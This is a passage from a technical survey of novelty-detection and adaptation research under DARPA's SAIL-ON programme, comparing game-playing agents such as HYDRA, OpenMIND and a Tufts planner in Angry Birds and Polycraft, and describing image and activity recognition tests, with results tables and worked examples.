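The comparison with people comes from *NovPhy*, which has levels built around five physical tasks: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several forces, and making an object roll, fall or slide onto it. *NovPhy* combines each task with eight novelties, one for each type in the novelty hierarchy, for a total of 40 combinations.

The researchers designed the changed levels so that an agent had to deal with the novelty to solve them. This avoids the problem in Monopoly, where an agent could play a whole trial without meeting the changed rule. The changed levels also need different solutions from the normal ones. The researchers conceded that this makes detection easy in principle, because an agent only has to notice that its usual shots no longer work.

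The 47 volunteers were 20 to 35 years old and had little or no experience with the game. Each played 10 trials, which consisted of one to four normal levels followed by four novel ones. After every level, they said whether they had noticed a novelty. The agents played 40 trials of each combination, with one to 40 normal levels followed by 40 novel ones.

The table compares people with Datalab, an agent that uses hand-written strategies and won the annual Angry Birds competition for AI agents in 2014 and 2015. The best possible delay is 1.

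| Type | Change | Visible before the first shot? | People: CDT share | People: delay | Datalab: CDT share | Datalab: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block is pink | Yes | 100% | 1.03 | 65% | 7.85 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | Yes | 95% | 1.05 | 49% | 10.96 |
| Actions | An existing updraft gets stronger | No | 90% | 1.19 | 44% | 10.11 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | No | 95% | 1.14 | 42% | 5.87 |
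| Relations | The slingshot is on the right | Yes | 100% | 1.02 | 27% | 3.47 |
| Environment | Gravity pulls upward | Yes | 96% | 1.00 | 44% | 4.75 |
| Goals | The updraft becomes a downdraft | No | 92% | 1.12 | 43% | 11.62 |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | No | 97% | 1.02 | 46% | 7.36 |

People took slightly longer to detect the updraft and magnet novelties, which they could notice only from how objects moved. People's lowest CDT share was for the stronger updraft in levels that required a single force. In that case, a small correction to the shooting angle was enough, and people who missed the novelty adapted as well as those who detected it.

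Datalab's correct detection rate was 46% on the four novelties visible from the start, barely higher than its 43% on the updraft and magnet novelties. Its detector monitored only how often the agent passed levels, so the pink pig's color did not affect detection. Eagle's Wing, another former champion with the same kind of detector, also averaged 45% overall.

Even these scores may overstate how well the agents detected novelty, because the researchers tried several detector settings for each agent and reported the one with the highest CDT share. An agent that shot at random correctly detected 28% of the novelties and scored 55% on the magnetic objects, higher than both former champions. But people also had one advantage, because their shorter stretch of normal play gave them fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

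### How large the human lead was

The researchers told the seven learning agents when the novelty began, so these agents have adaptation scores but no detection scores. Three of them used the same deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning method like the CartPole baseline agent's. DQN Offline stopped learning before the trial, while DQN Online continued ordinary training. DQN Adapt had an extra component, NAPPING, which the ANU group had developed for adapting to novelty.

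The table gives the share of levels passed late in the novel stretch.

| Type | People | DQN Offline | DQN Online | DQN Adapt | People's lead over DQN Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% | 16 points |
| Agents | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% | 12 points |
| Actions | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% | 22 points |
| Interactions | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% | −6 points |
| Relations | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97 points |
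| Environment | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 91 points |
| Goals | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% | 33 points |
| Events | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 55 points |

DQN Offline and DQN Adapt share the same network and training, so the large differences between them are good evidence of adaptation. With the fan, for example, NAPPING raised the pass rate from 6% to 73%. Most of the 79% pass rate for the pink objects came from resilience, since the agent already passed 65% without adapting. NAPPING did not help against the storm. A second network, the relational agent, gave similar results.

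The agents had far more practice than the people. The agents' scores cover the last 20 of 40 novel levels, while the human scores cover the last two of four. DQN Adapt and its relational counterpart beat people only on the magnetic objects, and after four levels these agents had not yet caught up with people.

People outperformed the agents most when the slingshot moved to the right and when gravity pulled upward. The learning agents aimed with a program from ANU that calculates where to release the bird to hit a target under normal conditions. NAPPING didn't correct that program, so the agents kept aiming as if nothing had changed. The random agent, which didn't use the program, passed 3% of the levels with reversed gravity, more than any other agent.

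The ANU group developed NAPPING, chose the novelties and ran the experiment, so the results for the agents with NAPPING come from the group's test of its own method.

### How HYDRA repairs its model

Researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University developed HYDRA, an agent that can correct the physics it uses to aim. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent. Its model of the game has separate values for gravity, the speed of the birds and the health of the pigs, among others. The developers supplied starting values because the game does not reveal the actual ones.

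The model covers the agent's own actions, sudden events such as a bird hitting a block, and continuous processes such as a bird's flight. A planner simulates possible shots with this model and picks one that it expects to hit a pig. HYDRA then checks for novelty in three ways:

- An object recognizer compares each object's shape and colors with 13 known types. If its confidence in the best match is below 65%, HYDRA treats the object as new.
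- A mismatch score, which the paper calls an inconsistency score, measures the difference between what the planner predicted and what happened.
- A neural network predicts how many points each shot should earn, and HYDRA looks for large errors in that prediction.

An unknown object is enough for HYDRA to declare a novelty. Otherwise, the mismatch score or the error in predicted points must exceed its threshold in more than three levels in a row.

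In general, the mismatch score is the average distance between the predicted and observed states, with less weight on later states because small errors build up over time:

mismatch = (1 ÷ n) × Σ γⁱ × distance between observed state i and predicted state i

Here n is the number of states and γ is a number between 0 and 1. For Science Birds, the developers replaced this with a simpler score that concentrates on what matters for winning:

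mismatch = sum over all shots of (50 × pigs whose fate the planner got wrong + error in the bird's maximum height)

The threshold is 10, so a single wrong prediction about a pig exceeds it.

HYDRA repairs the model by searching for small changes that make its predictions fit the observations. In Science Birds, it can raise or lower gravity by 0.1, the bird's speed by 1, or a setting for the pigs' health by 50. After each change, it simulates the same shots and recalculates the mismatch. The search favors a low mismatch and few changes, and stops once the mismatch falls below the threshold. A faster version, focused repair, assumes that only one value has changed, so it never combines changes to different values.

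### One change in gravity, step by step

In this invented example, the bird leaves the slingshot at 28 units per second horizontally and 28 upward. Two standard formulas give its path:

maximum height = 28² ÷ (2 × gravity)

distance = 2 × 28 × 28 ÷ gravity

With the normal gravity of 9.8, the bird should rise 40 units, land 160 units away and hit the only pig. The evaluators then raise gravity to 14. The bird rises only 28 units and lands 112 units away, so the pig survives. The planner predicted the wrong outcome for one pig and was off by 12 units in height, which gives a mismatch of 62.

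After four levels like this, HYDRA declares a novelty and starts adjusting gravity in its model. Suppose a bird landing within 4 units of the pig counts as a hit.

| Gravity in the model | Predicted height | Predicted distance | Predicted result | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 40.0 | 160.0 | Hit | 62.0 |
| 10.1 | 38.8 | 155.2 | Miss | 10.8 |
| 10.4 | 37.7 | 150.8 | Miss | 9.7 |
| 14.0 | 28.0 | 112.0 | Miss | 0.0 |

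A search that changes only gravity stops at 10.4, far below the true value of 14, because the mismatch is then below 10. The planner's next shot, aimed using 10.4, also falls short, so HYDRA has to repair the model again and may need several rounds before it hits the pig.

HYDRA could also misidentify the cause. Reducing the bird's launch speed by 2 takes only two changes and lowers the mismatch to about 8, while adjusting gravity takes six changes, so the search might select the speed explanation. Because the bird's path depends only on gravity divided by the square of its speed, HYDRA could then aim correctly but mispredict how fast blocks fall.

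### HYDRA's self-run tests

Mohan and colleagues ran their own tests with novelties that came with Science Birds, 3D CartPole and Polycraft. For the adaptation tests, they picked changes they expected HYDRA to handle.

| Domain | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | The cart is 10 times as heavy | Score fell to about 40%, then returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes |
| CartPole | Pushes are two or four times as strong | Score fell by 80% to 90%, then recovered fully within a few episodes |
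| CartPole | The pole is three or four times as long | Score fell, then largely recovered |
| CartPole | Gravity rises from 9.81 to 20 | No significant drop and no repair |
| CartPole | Gravity rises to 40 | Slightly lower score; one repair attempt in 30% of trials |
| CartPole | Gravity rises to 80 | No recovery, because the pole became uncontrollable |
| Science Birds | Gravity is stronger | Pass rate fell, then recovered by the 28th of 30 levels |
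| Science Birds | Hitting the lower pig brings down a platform, which shields the other pig | About half the levels passed after HYDRA changed its shooting order |
| Polycraft | Trees yield two, three or five times as many logs | Average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

Each of the 10 trials with the heavier cart had 30 episodes, seven of them normal. This test is the best evidence that the repairs work, because Mohan and colleagues also tested the same planner without them, and its performance stayed low. A DQN agent that continued training had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes. In one repair, HYDRA correctly changed the cart's mass from 1 to 10. The remaining mismatch was 0.0068, below the CartPole threshold of 0.009. Focused repair took 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the full search.

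When gravity roughly doubled, HYDRA attempted no repair, which means that it did not detect the change, but it was resilient.

The evidence from Science Birds is thinner. The gravity test had only five trials, and HYDRA also sometimes failed normal levels. The time HYDRA took to find a useful repair varied a lot between trials. Mohan and colleagues didn't report how HYDRA would have done in Science Birds without repairs.

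They did make that comparison for the collapsing platform, again in five trials. HYDRA normally shoots first at the pig it can reach with the lowest angle. With this novelty, hitting that pig brings down the platform, and the debris blocks any shot at the other pig. The version that kept its usual order failed completely. The other version moved the first target to the end of its list whenever the plan failed. It then shot in the right order, but it had only two birds for two pigs and hit the harder pig about half the time.

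In Polycraft, HYDRA updated the number of logs in its model after one game in all three versions. More logs save work even for an agent that does not notice them, and the test included no such agent for comparison. Each of the three 50-game trials began with the novelty already in place, so the test could not measure false alarms.

Except for the platform, each adaptation test changed a quantity that the developers had already made adjustable in HYDRA. HYDRA's search can find a new value for gravity, but it cannot add a storm to a model that has no storms. Coltrane can try changing the structure of its model, which gives it more possible explanations to test.

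### Which changes HYDRA's detectors noticed

Mohan and colleagues reported that HYDRA's object recognizer detected new objects with 100% accuracy in six types of level, but that it mistook a new orange bird for a red one and reported no novelty. HYDRA could still play the level with the orange bird.

They tested the points predictor by measuring how well its errors separated novel shots from normal ones. They used AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel shot has a larger error than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

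| Change in Science Birds | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gravity no longer affects birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly adds health to nearby pigs | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills birds | 0.764 |
| The blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| There is a new styrofoam block | 0.536 |
| There is a new orange bird | 0.536 |
| A new object teleports birds | 0.530 |
| A storm pushes birds | 0.528 |

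The predictor was useful for the first four changes and little better than chance for the other five. Some of the changes it missed involve new objects, which the recognizer might catch, but both detectors missed the orange bird. AUC is based on individual shots, so it cannot be compared with a CDT share.

### The AIBIRDS novelty track

HYDRA also took part in a sealed evaluation, the first novelty track of the AIBIRDS competition, which ANU ran in 2021. According to Xue and colleagues, six teams entered without knowing the novelties:

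- an egg-shaped object that costs 10,000 points when hit
- a bird that slides along the ground
- red pigs
- a stronger launch for red birds
- a game turned upside down
- swapped color channels

Each trial had up to 10 normal games followed by 40 novel ones. There were 10 trials per novelty and 10 without novelty, so each agent played about 3,500 games. The organizers calculated the detection score by multiplying the CDT share by 40 minus the delay. The best possible delay is again 1.

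| Agent | CDT share | Delay (games) | Detection score | Points in novel games (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.23 | 24.52 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.13 | 24.58 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.86 | 25.12 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.00 | 2.44 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.49 | 26.32 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.00 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

HYDRA had the highest CDT share, but OpenMIND won the detection prize because it detected novelty much faster. If the 2021 version of HYDRA already waited for more than three suspicious levels in a row, that rule would explain part of its delay.

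BamBirds and Shiro may not have detected anything. Some trials could start with the novelty already in place, and an agent that reported novelty in the first game of every trial would be right in those trials and wrong in the rest. It would have a very low CDT share and a delay of exactly 1, as these two did.

BamBirds nevertheless earned almost as many points as HYDRA, and it had the highest score on the egg-shaped object and the sliding bird. It had won the previous standard competition, so it may just have been good at ordinary Angry Birds. Each agent's score without novelty would help settle this, but the results do not include those scores.

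OpenMIND had the opposite result on the upside-down game and the swapped colors. It reported the novelty in the first novel game of every trial, which gave it the maximum detection score of 39, but it earned only 3.9 million points, fewer than every other agent except Shiro. CIMARRON earned the most, 9.2 million, with a detection score of 18.9.

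## Polycraft: making a pogo stick when the world has changed

In Polycraft, the agent has to gather materials, trade and craft to make a pogo stick. The University of Texas at Dallas (UT Dallas) built the domain on its own modification of Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and build things from them. The fullest public results are for an agent from Tufts University. In a sealed evaluation with 72 novelties, the agent's most successful version made the pogo stick in 61% of the changed games and correctly detected the novelty in 81% of trials.

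### The task

Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023), in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*, describe the original version. The agent starts in a field of 30 by 30 blocks with five trees, a crafting table and unbreakable walls. It has to:

1. chop down trees for wood
2. craft the wood into planks and sticks, and make a tree tap from them
3. place the tap on a tree that is still standing and collect rubber
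4. craft the pogo stick from planks, sticks and rubber

The evaluation of the Tufts agent used a harder version with one or two extra rooms, two traders and a rival that collects materials for its own pogo stick. The agent also has to mine diamonds and platinum, trade with the traders, and find the key to a safe. It perceives only the room it is in.

The agent sends one command at a time, such as moving, breaking a block or trading. It can teleport to any block it names, so it does not have to learn to navigate. It can ask for a screenshot or a list of everything around it, and it uses a separate command to report novelty.

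The score for a game is a reward for making the pogo stick minus a penalty for each command, or zero if the agent fails. Teleporting 10 blocks, for example, carries 10 times the penalty of walking one. An agent that explores for a long time therefore scores less even if it eventually succeeds.

UT Dallas published 547 practice scenarios for this task and a second one, in which the agent carries an object through a set of rooms.

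### How the Tufts agent notices a change

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built around a planner. The agent stores facts about the world, along with each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects. Breaking a tree, for instance, should produce logs. The planner, an off-the-shelf program called Metric-FF, looks for a series of actions that ends with a pogo stick.

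Each action description doubles as a prediction, and the agent treats a failed prediction as a sign of novelty. This can happen in several ways:

- The list of surroundings contains something the agent has no record of.
- The planner finds no way to make a pogo stick.
- An action's preconditions should hold by now but do not.
- An action does not have its expected effects, or has unexpected ones.

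The agent also uses two neural networks to detect changes that these checks might miss. The first is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the developers trained it only on normal scenes, it should reconstruct unfamiliar things badly, so a large error suggests novelty. However, its output doesn't identify the novelty for the planner, and the agent can do little with a purely visual detection.

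The second network, called the actor model here, learns how traders and rivals behave in normal games. It then estimates how likely each of their actions is and flags the very unlikely ones.

### How it tries to recover

When the agent meets something new, it spends a limited time investigating before it plans. It might interact with an unknown character or break an unknown block. If an action later fails, the agent's response depends on how the action failed.

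| What went wrong | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The preconditions no longer hold | Corrects its facts and plans again |
| Only some of the expected effects occurred | Rewrites the action's effects and plans again |
| None of the expected effects occurred | Repeats the action, looks for a missing precondition, tries related actions, and finally turns to reinforcement learning |

A missing precondition might be that the agent must now hold a tool to break a tree. Related actions include doing something else to the same tree or breaking a different kind of tree.

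Reinforcement learning trains a small neural network to replace the broken action. The network does not have to learn the whole task, because the planner takes over whenever the network achieves what the old action used to achieve. The planner then tries to finish the pogo stick, and the network gets its main reward only if that plan works.

### Four kinds of novelty

Goel and colleagues sort novelties by what they do to an agent's plans:

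- A **prohibitive** novelty leaves the agent with no working plan based on what it knows, although a working plan exists once it knows about the novelty.
- An **obstructive** novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail when the agent carries it out. This matters only if the plan needs that action.
- A **beneficial** novelty allows a working plan that is shorter than every working plan the agent could make without knowing about it.
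- A **nuisance** novelty offers no such saving. For every working plan that uses it, the agent already has one that is at least as short.

These kinds depend on the agent, so a change that is prohibitive for one may be a nuisance for another. The CartPole team defined a nuisance differently, using scores rather than plans.

These kinds of novelty can overlap. In one example, the agent can no longer craft a pogo stick, but a new character called the supplier gives it a finished one. Goel and colleagues classify this novelty as beneficial because the new plan is shorter than the usual one. It also fits their definition of prohibitive, since none of the old plans works.

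A clearer prohibitive novelty moves the traders from the main room to a side room. The agent handles it like this:

1. It looks around the main room and sees no traders.
2. It learns which trades are available only by talking to traders, so the planner has no trades to use and finds no plan.
3. The agent takes this as a sign of novelty and sets itself the goal of exploring places it cannot currently see.
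4. It enters the side rooms and finds the traders.
5. It asks them for their offers and stores each offer as a new action.
6. The planner now finds a plan, and the agent makes the pogo stick.

The agent doesn't need reinforcement learning here, because the traders still work as before and it only has to find them.

### The sealed evaluation

The evaluators tested the agent on 288 novelties, with three trials for each. Each trial had 50 games, and the first 5 to 20 were normal. The developers knew 216 of the novelties, including some that the evaluators had concealed in earlier phases and then revealed. The other 72 were still secret and all belonged to the types that SAIL-ON introduced last: environment, goals and events.

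The table covers only those 72 concealed novelties, or 216 trials for each version of the agent. The share of missed trials can be calculated from the other two detection figures.

| Version | CDT share | False alarms | Missed | Delay (games) | NRP | Novel games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and exploration | 79.9% | 3.7% | 16.4% | 1.34 | 0.648 | 57.1% |
| With actor model | 89.5% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 0.91 | 0.655 | 57.2% |
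| With reinforcement learning | 81.0% | 1.9% | 17.1% | 1.23 | 0.682 | 61.3% |
| With both | 89.6% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 0.33 | 0.581 | 54.7% |

The actor model cut the share of missed trials by two thirds but did not increase the number of games the agent completed. Reinforcement learning added about four percentage points to the completion rate. The evaluators ran each version only once because the tests took so much computing time, and some of these small differences may be due to chance.

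The version with both additions had the highest CDT share and the lowest completion rate. Goel and colleagues think the two additions interfered with each other. As the reinforcement learner explores, it changes the surroundings, which can change how the other characters behave. The actor model then flags that behavior as novel, and the agent spends more time investigating. The drop in completion varied by type of novelty, though they describe it as consistent. Across all 288 novelties, adding the actor model to the version with reinforcement learning cut completion from 57% to 42% for events, but only from 82% to 80% for objects.

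The simplest version completed 67.7% of games with known novelties, about 11 percentage points more than with concealed ones. Concealment may not explain the gap, because the concealed set contained only three types of novelty, including environment, the hardest type.

The baseline agent, also a planner, scored within 15% of the Tufts agent before the novelty. Goel and colleagues report that its scores fell significantly afterward but don't say by how much, so readers cannot calculate PTI or tell how many of the completed games the baseline agent would also have completed.

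A separate team ran the evaluation, but the paper is not an outside account, because two of its authors, Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of UT Dallas, also helped write the paper on the test platform.

### Results by type of novelty

Goel and colleagues report results by type only for known and concealed novelties combined. They keep attributes and representations as separate categories, as in the older scheme, for a total of ten. These are the figures for the simplest version.

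| Type | Example | CDT share | False alarms | Novel games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Fences block access to trees | 95.9% | 1.6% | 82.9% |
| Attributes | A new kind of tree gives no rubber | 86.7% | 3.5% | 58.5% |
| Representations | Item names are partly scrambled | 85.0% | 2.8% | 66.7% |
| Agents | A thief steals the agent's items | 92.3% | 7.7% | 52.6% |
| Actions | The rival offers trades and the traders do not | 61.1% | 0.0% | 94.4% |
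| Relations | Traders appear in other areas | 96.3% | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| Interactions | Traders are sometimes busy | 64.2% | 1.9% | 65.4% |
| Environment | Wind changes how the agent moves | 92.2% | 4.4% | 41.1% |
| Goals | The rival looks for different resources | 70.0% | 4.4% | 81.2% |
| Events | Trees rot and grow back | 77.3% | 2.3% | 48.8% |

The agent missed 39% of the action novelties and still completed 94% of the games, so most of those changes had little effect on its performance. The actor model raised the CDT share to 74% for action novelties and 96% for goal novelties, but the agent had little lost performance to recover.

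By contrast, the agent nearly always detected environment novelties but completed only 41% of the games, possibly because it never rewrites its description of a failed movement. A mistake there could leave it unable to move at all. Instead, it tries the movement again, which would not help much against a steady wind.

The traders example is more encouraging than the average result. When the novelty was a changed relation, the agent detected every change but completed fewer than half the games.

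### Why the agent failed

The failures that Goel and colleagues explain involve novelties they describe openly, so they may not be typical of failures on the concealed novelties. Several of the explained failures come from shortcuts the developers took to save time.

In one novelty, the tree tap no longer yields rubber in the usual way, and the agent has to break the tap to get it. The agent could have found this by trying other actions on the tap, but the developers had limited that strategy to actions involving a single object because the number of combinations grows quickly. Collecting rubber involves two objects, the tap and the tree, so the agent gave up without trying to break the tap.

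The agent did occasionally succeed by accident. If the rival chopped down the tree first, the agent had to move its tap to another tree. It broke the tap to pick it up, found rubber in its inventory and recorded the new effect.

The same limit caused trouble when birch trees that gave no rubber appeared. The agent did well if the planner happened to choose an oak, but gave up if it chose a birch. The version with reinforcement learning got around this by chopping down every birch, which left only oaks for the planner to choose.

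In a third failure, the chests held different items. The agent opened one, found rubber and assumed the others held rubber too, so it never found the remaining ingredients. The developers had made the reinforcement learner favor newly discovered actions, so it kept opening chests and collected everything it needed.

The actor model missed changes that showed only when the agent interacted with a character. In one novelty, the rival behaved normally but would trade if the agent approached it. The agent had no reason to approach, so the actor model never detected the change. This resembles the case of the Monopoly rules that the ASU-Tufts agent never encountered.

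The agent can also succeed without detecting a novelty. When the rival started going for diamonds first, the simplest version of the agent reported no novelty but coped fairly well, because its planner also happened to put diamonds first.

The agent cannot detect things it has no sensor for, such as sounds, or form entirely new categories. Goel and colleagues also warn that where the agent can't undo its actions, the reinforcement learner could make the goal unreachable while exploring. Chopping down the birches was harmless only because the oaks still gave rubber.

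### Tests of separate components

The developers also tested parts of the agent separately. To test the reinforcement learning part, they used a simpler grid world and designed four novelties that no other part of the agent could solve. Each result is an average over 10 trials of 50 games.

| Novelty | Completed without reinforcement learning | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| "This is just random..." | 2% | 21% |
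| "Convince me." | 0% | 59% |
| "Sapling can't grow here!" | 5% | 10% |
| "Show me your card first." | 0% | 21% |

The gains are much larger than the four points in the sealed test, as expected when the developers pick problems that need this component. The learner could not solve the sapling problem, which depended on where the agent stood, because it could not control the agent's movements finely enough.

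*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) applies a similar mix of planning and learning to robot manipulation. It introduces novelties one after another, much as Langley had proposed. Its learner also uses curiosity to decide what to explore.

The developers tested the actor model on seven known novelties in which familiar characters behaved differently. It correctly detected the novelty in 65% of trials (CDT) and raised false alarms in 3%.

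An outside team supplied nine visual novelties that the developers had not seen, to test the autoencoder. The developers had set its threshold so that 95% of its reports would be correct on known novelties, but on the new ones 85% were correct. It found 85% of the novel games but also flagged about 30% of the normal ones, a rate that would spoil almost every trial under SAIL-ON's rules.

In the full evaluation on all 288 novelties, an agent that used only vision had a CDT share of 57%. It raised false alarms in 34% of trials, about ten times as many as the simplest version, even though its threshold was presumably stricter in this evaluation.

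### NovelCraft: finding new objects in pictures

The Tufts group published the pictures used in this work as a dataset. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers make the problem too easy by usually testing visual detectors on photographs of a single, well-centered object. An agent walking through a world may see a new object far away, at the edge of the picture or behind something else.

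NovelCraft contains the images and object lists that an agent received while making pogo sticks. The researchers inserted 51 kinds of object that have no effect on the task, such as jukeboxes and explosives, and added two changes from UT Dallas that do affect it: fences around trees and a more productive kind of tree. They kept an image from a changed game only if the new object filled at least 1% of the picture, which left 3,530 of about 21,000 such images in the test set.

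Some detectors need several familiar categories to train on, so the researchers counted the ordinary game and four of the changes as normal. They compared five detectors. Three of them, NDCC, ODIN and the deep ensemble, build on networks that classify images, and the ensemble averages five such networks. Another detector, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around normal images.

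The table ranks the detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a novel image scores higher than a normal one. The next column shows how many novel images each detector found when at least 80% of its reports had to be correct. The last column shows how many normal images it did not flag when it had to find 95% of the novel ones.

| Detector | AUC | Novel images found at 80% precision | Normal images left alone at 95% recall |
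|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 0.745 | 2.55% | 9.3% |
| ODIN | 0.705 | 0.11% | 0.0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.689 | 2.72% | 22.0% |
| One-class SVM | 0.584 | 0.00% | 9.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.554 | 2.86% | 0.0% |

The ensemble had the lowest AUC but found the most novel images when false alarms had to be rare. ODIN, which ranked second by AUC, found almost none. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, since each allowed only one or two false alarms among 890 normal images. None of the five methods found even 3% of the novel images under this condition.

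### Why the ranking can reverse

AUC takes every pair of images into account, but a detector that must avoid false alarms can use only its highest scores. Here is an invented example with 750 normal images and 250 novel ones.

Detector A gives its highest scores to 75 normal images, perhaps because they were taken from odd angles. The 250 novel images come next, followed by the other 675 normal ones. Each novel image outscores 90% of the normal images, so the AUC is 0.9.

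Detector B gives its highest scores to 50 of the novel images. It cannot distinguish the other 200 from normal images and scores them at random. Its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct among its 50 highest scores | 0 | 50 |
| Best possible precision | 250 ÷ 325 = 77% | 50 ÷ 50 = 100% |

Detector A has to report 75 normal images before it reaches a novel one, so it can never be right 80% of the time. Detector B finds a fifth of the novel images with no false alarms.

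SAIL-ON's strict rule on false alarms favors a detector like B. An agent in NovelCraft sees about 50 images per game. If it wrongly flagged one normal image in 890, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 50% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 12 normal games.

### Combining pictures with the list of objects

Feeney and colleagues also tested whether the object list could help the visual detector. An unfamiliar name in the list would immediately reveal most novelties, so the researchers hid such names. They used only changes that affect play, including a thief and a helpful supplier. Their symbolic detector predicts the game's next state from the previous two or five states and measures the error. The combined detector puts this error and the autoencoder's on the same scale, then adds them.

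| Detector | AUC | Novel games found | Normal games left alone | Delay (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 0.816 | 66.5% | 80.6% | 14.4 |
| Object list only, five states | 0.815 | 5.0% | 98.5% | 32.9 |
| Both, five states | 0.852 | 75.1% | 77.6% | 12.7 |
| Both, two states | 0.805 | 5.0% | 98.5% | 33.1 |

The last three columns use a threshold for 95% precision. With five states, the combination found about nine percentage points more of the novel games and found them slightly sooner, but it also raised a few more false alarms. With two states, it did worse than pictures alone. These scores are for whole games, so they aren't comparable with the scores for single images.

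Novel games far outnumbered normal ones in this test, so a detector could reach 95% precision despite frequent false alarms. The better combined detector flagged 22% of the normal games. At that rate, false alarms would spoil about 95% of trials with 12 normal games each.

The researchers also asked a program to sort images into familiar and new categories, after telling it how many new categories to expect. It correctly placed 84% of images from familiar categories and 42% of those from new ones, often mistaking new categories for the ordinary game. A program that can detect an unfamiliar object may therefore still fail to recognize it the next time.

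### OpenMIND and the value of false alarms

Other SAIL-ON agents also made pogo sticks, among them Coltrane, HYDRA and OpenMIND.

OpenMIND, from the research company SIFT, uses the same planner as the Tufts agent but spends less effort on working out what has changed. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, in *OpenMIND* (2021), describe a set of simple responses that do not depend on the domain:

- Prefer a tool that makes an action cheaper.
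- Stop using an object on which an action keeps failing.
- Get rid of an unfamiliar object that is in the way, such as a fence.
- If nothing looks new but the usual plan has stopped working, try anything.

The agent treats each response as a hypothesis and tests it by acting on it. The right response to the same novelty can depend on how much effort it takes. For example, one Polycraft novelty involves an axe that reduces the effort of chopping trees. The agent should use the axe if it already has one, but ignore it if it has only the recipe, because making the axe takes more effort than it can save in a single game.

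Musliner and colleagues reported that OpenMIND's results in the sealed evaluations generally improved between months 12 and 18 of the program. They concluded that general strategies can work without an explanation of the novelty.

The scoring also had a weakness. The Angry Birds version of OpenMIND had a detector that reported novelty partly at random, and removing it lowered both the false-alarm share and the CDT share. False alarms had raised the agent's detection score because most of the games in the evaluation were novel.

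Polycraft's 50-game trials can produce the same effect. Suppose 12 games are normal and 38 are novel, and an agent ignores the game and reports novelty at random, with a 3.4% probability per game. It raises a false alarm in 34% of trials. In another 48%, its first report comes during the novel games and counts as a correct detection. The Tufts group's vision-only agent had the same false-alarm share and a CDT share of 57%, only nine points higher than the random agent's. Its average delay of 3.4 games is better evidence that it could see some of the changes, since the random agent would take about 14.

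## Recognition tasks: unknown images, activities and sensor patterns

In SAIL-ON's recognition tasks, the agent labels images, documents, videos or sensor readings and cannot act on the world they come from. Some novelties introduce classes new to the agent, such as an unfamiliar species of bird. Others change the conditions, for example by turning the camera or adding visitors to a home. In a smart-home test that followed the program's rules, an agent called OTACON detected the novelty in 59% of trials, missed it in 37% and raised false alarms in 3%. Most of the novelties it missed hardly affected its accuracy.

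### How a trial works

The program's software handled three such tasks, which DARPA SAIL-ON's *Protocol API* lists as image classification, document transcription and activity recognition. Under the procedure in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, the agent gives two kinds of answer:

- the probability that the world has changed
- a probability for each known class, plus one for "unknown"

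An agent's judgment about a single input can differ from its judgment about whether the world has changed. A bird classifier might call one blurred photo unknown without concluding that anything has changed permanently. If every photo from some point on is upside down, the world has changed, although each photo still shows a familiar species. In informed trials, agents receive a signal of the change, called the red light.

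The agent has to request the correct labels to find out whether its answers were right. Under the rules in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Feedback*, it must first report novelty. It can then ask about items it has already labeled in the latest batch, with a limit of 10% in the program's evaluations.

Suppose a batch has 100 photos, 20 of which show a new species, and the agent can request labels for 10. A random choice would include only two photos of the new species on average, so the agent does better to ask about the photos it is least sure about. An agent that misses the novelty gets no labels. One that reports novelty too early can request labels sooner, but its trial counts as a false alarm.

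Each label also carries limited information, because the correct label for every new species is the same, "unknown". The software also supported a procedure in which the agent would sort unknown items into new classes of its own, but DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* notes that DARPA's evaluation did not use it.

### New activities in video

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) describes KOWL-718, a public test of 718 human activities. The researchers came from the University of Notre Dame and two companies, Kitware and PAR Government. The DARPA contract that supported the program's evaluation software also supported this work, but the researchers ran the test themselves and chose both the novelties and the agents.

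The agent first learns 409 activities from Kinetics-400, a collection of labeled video clips. It then receives 10 batches of new clips, each mixing known activities with 14 to 46 new ones, such as ironing hair. The agent labels the clips and ranks them by priority for receiving correct labels. The evaluators supply labels for none, half or all of the batch's training clips, and the agent labels the clips again. Because every batch contains novelty, the test has no novelty-free period in which to count false-alarm trials.

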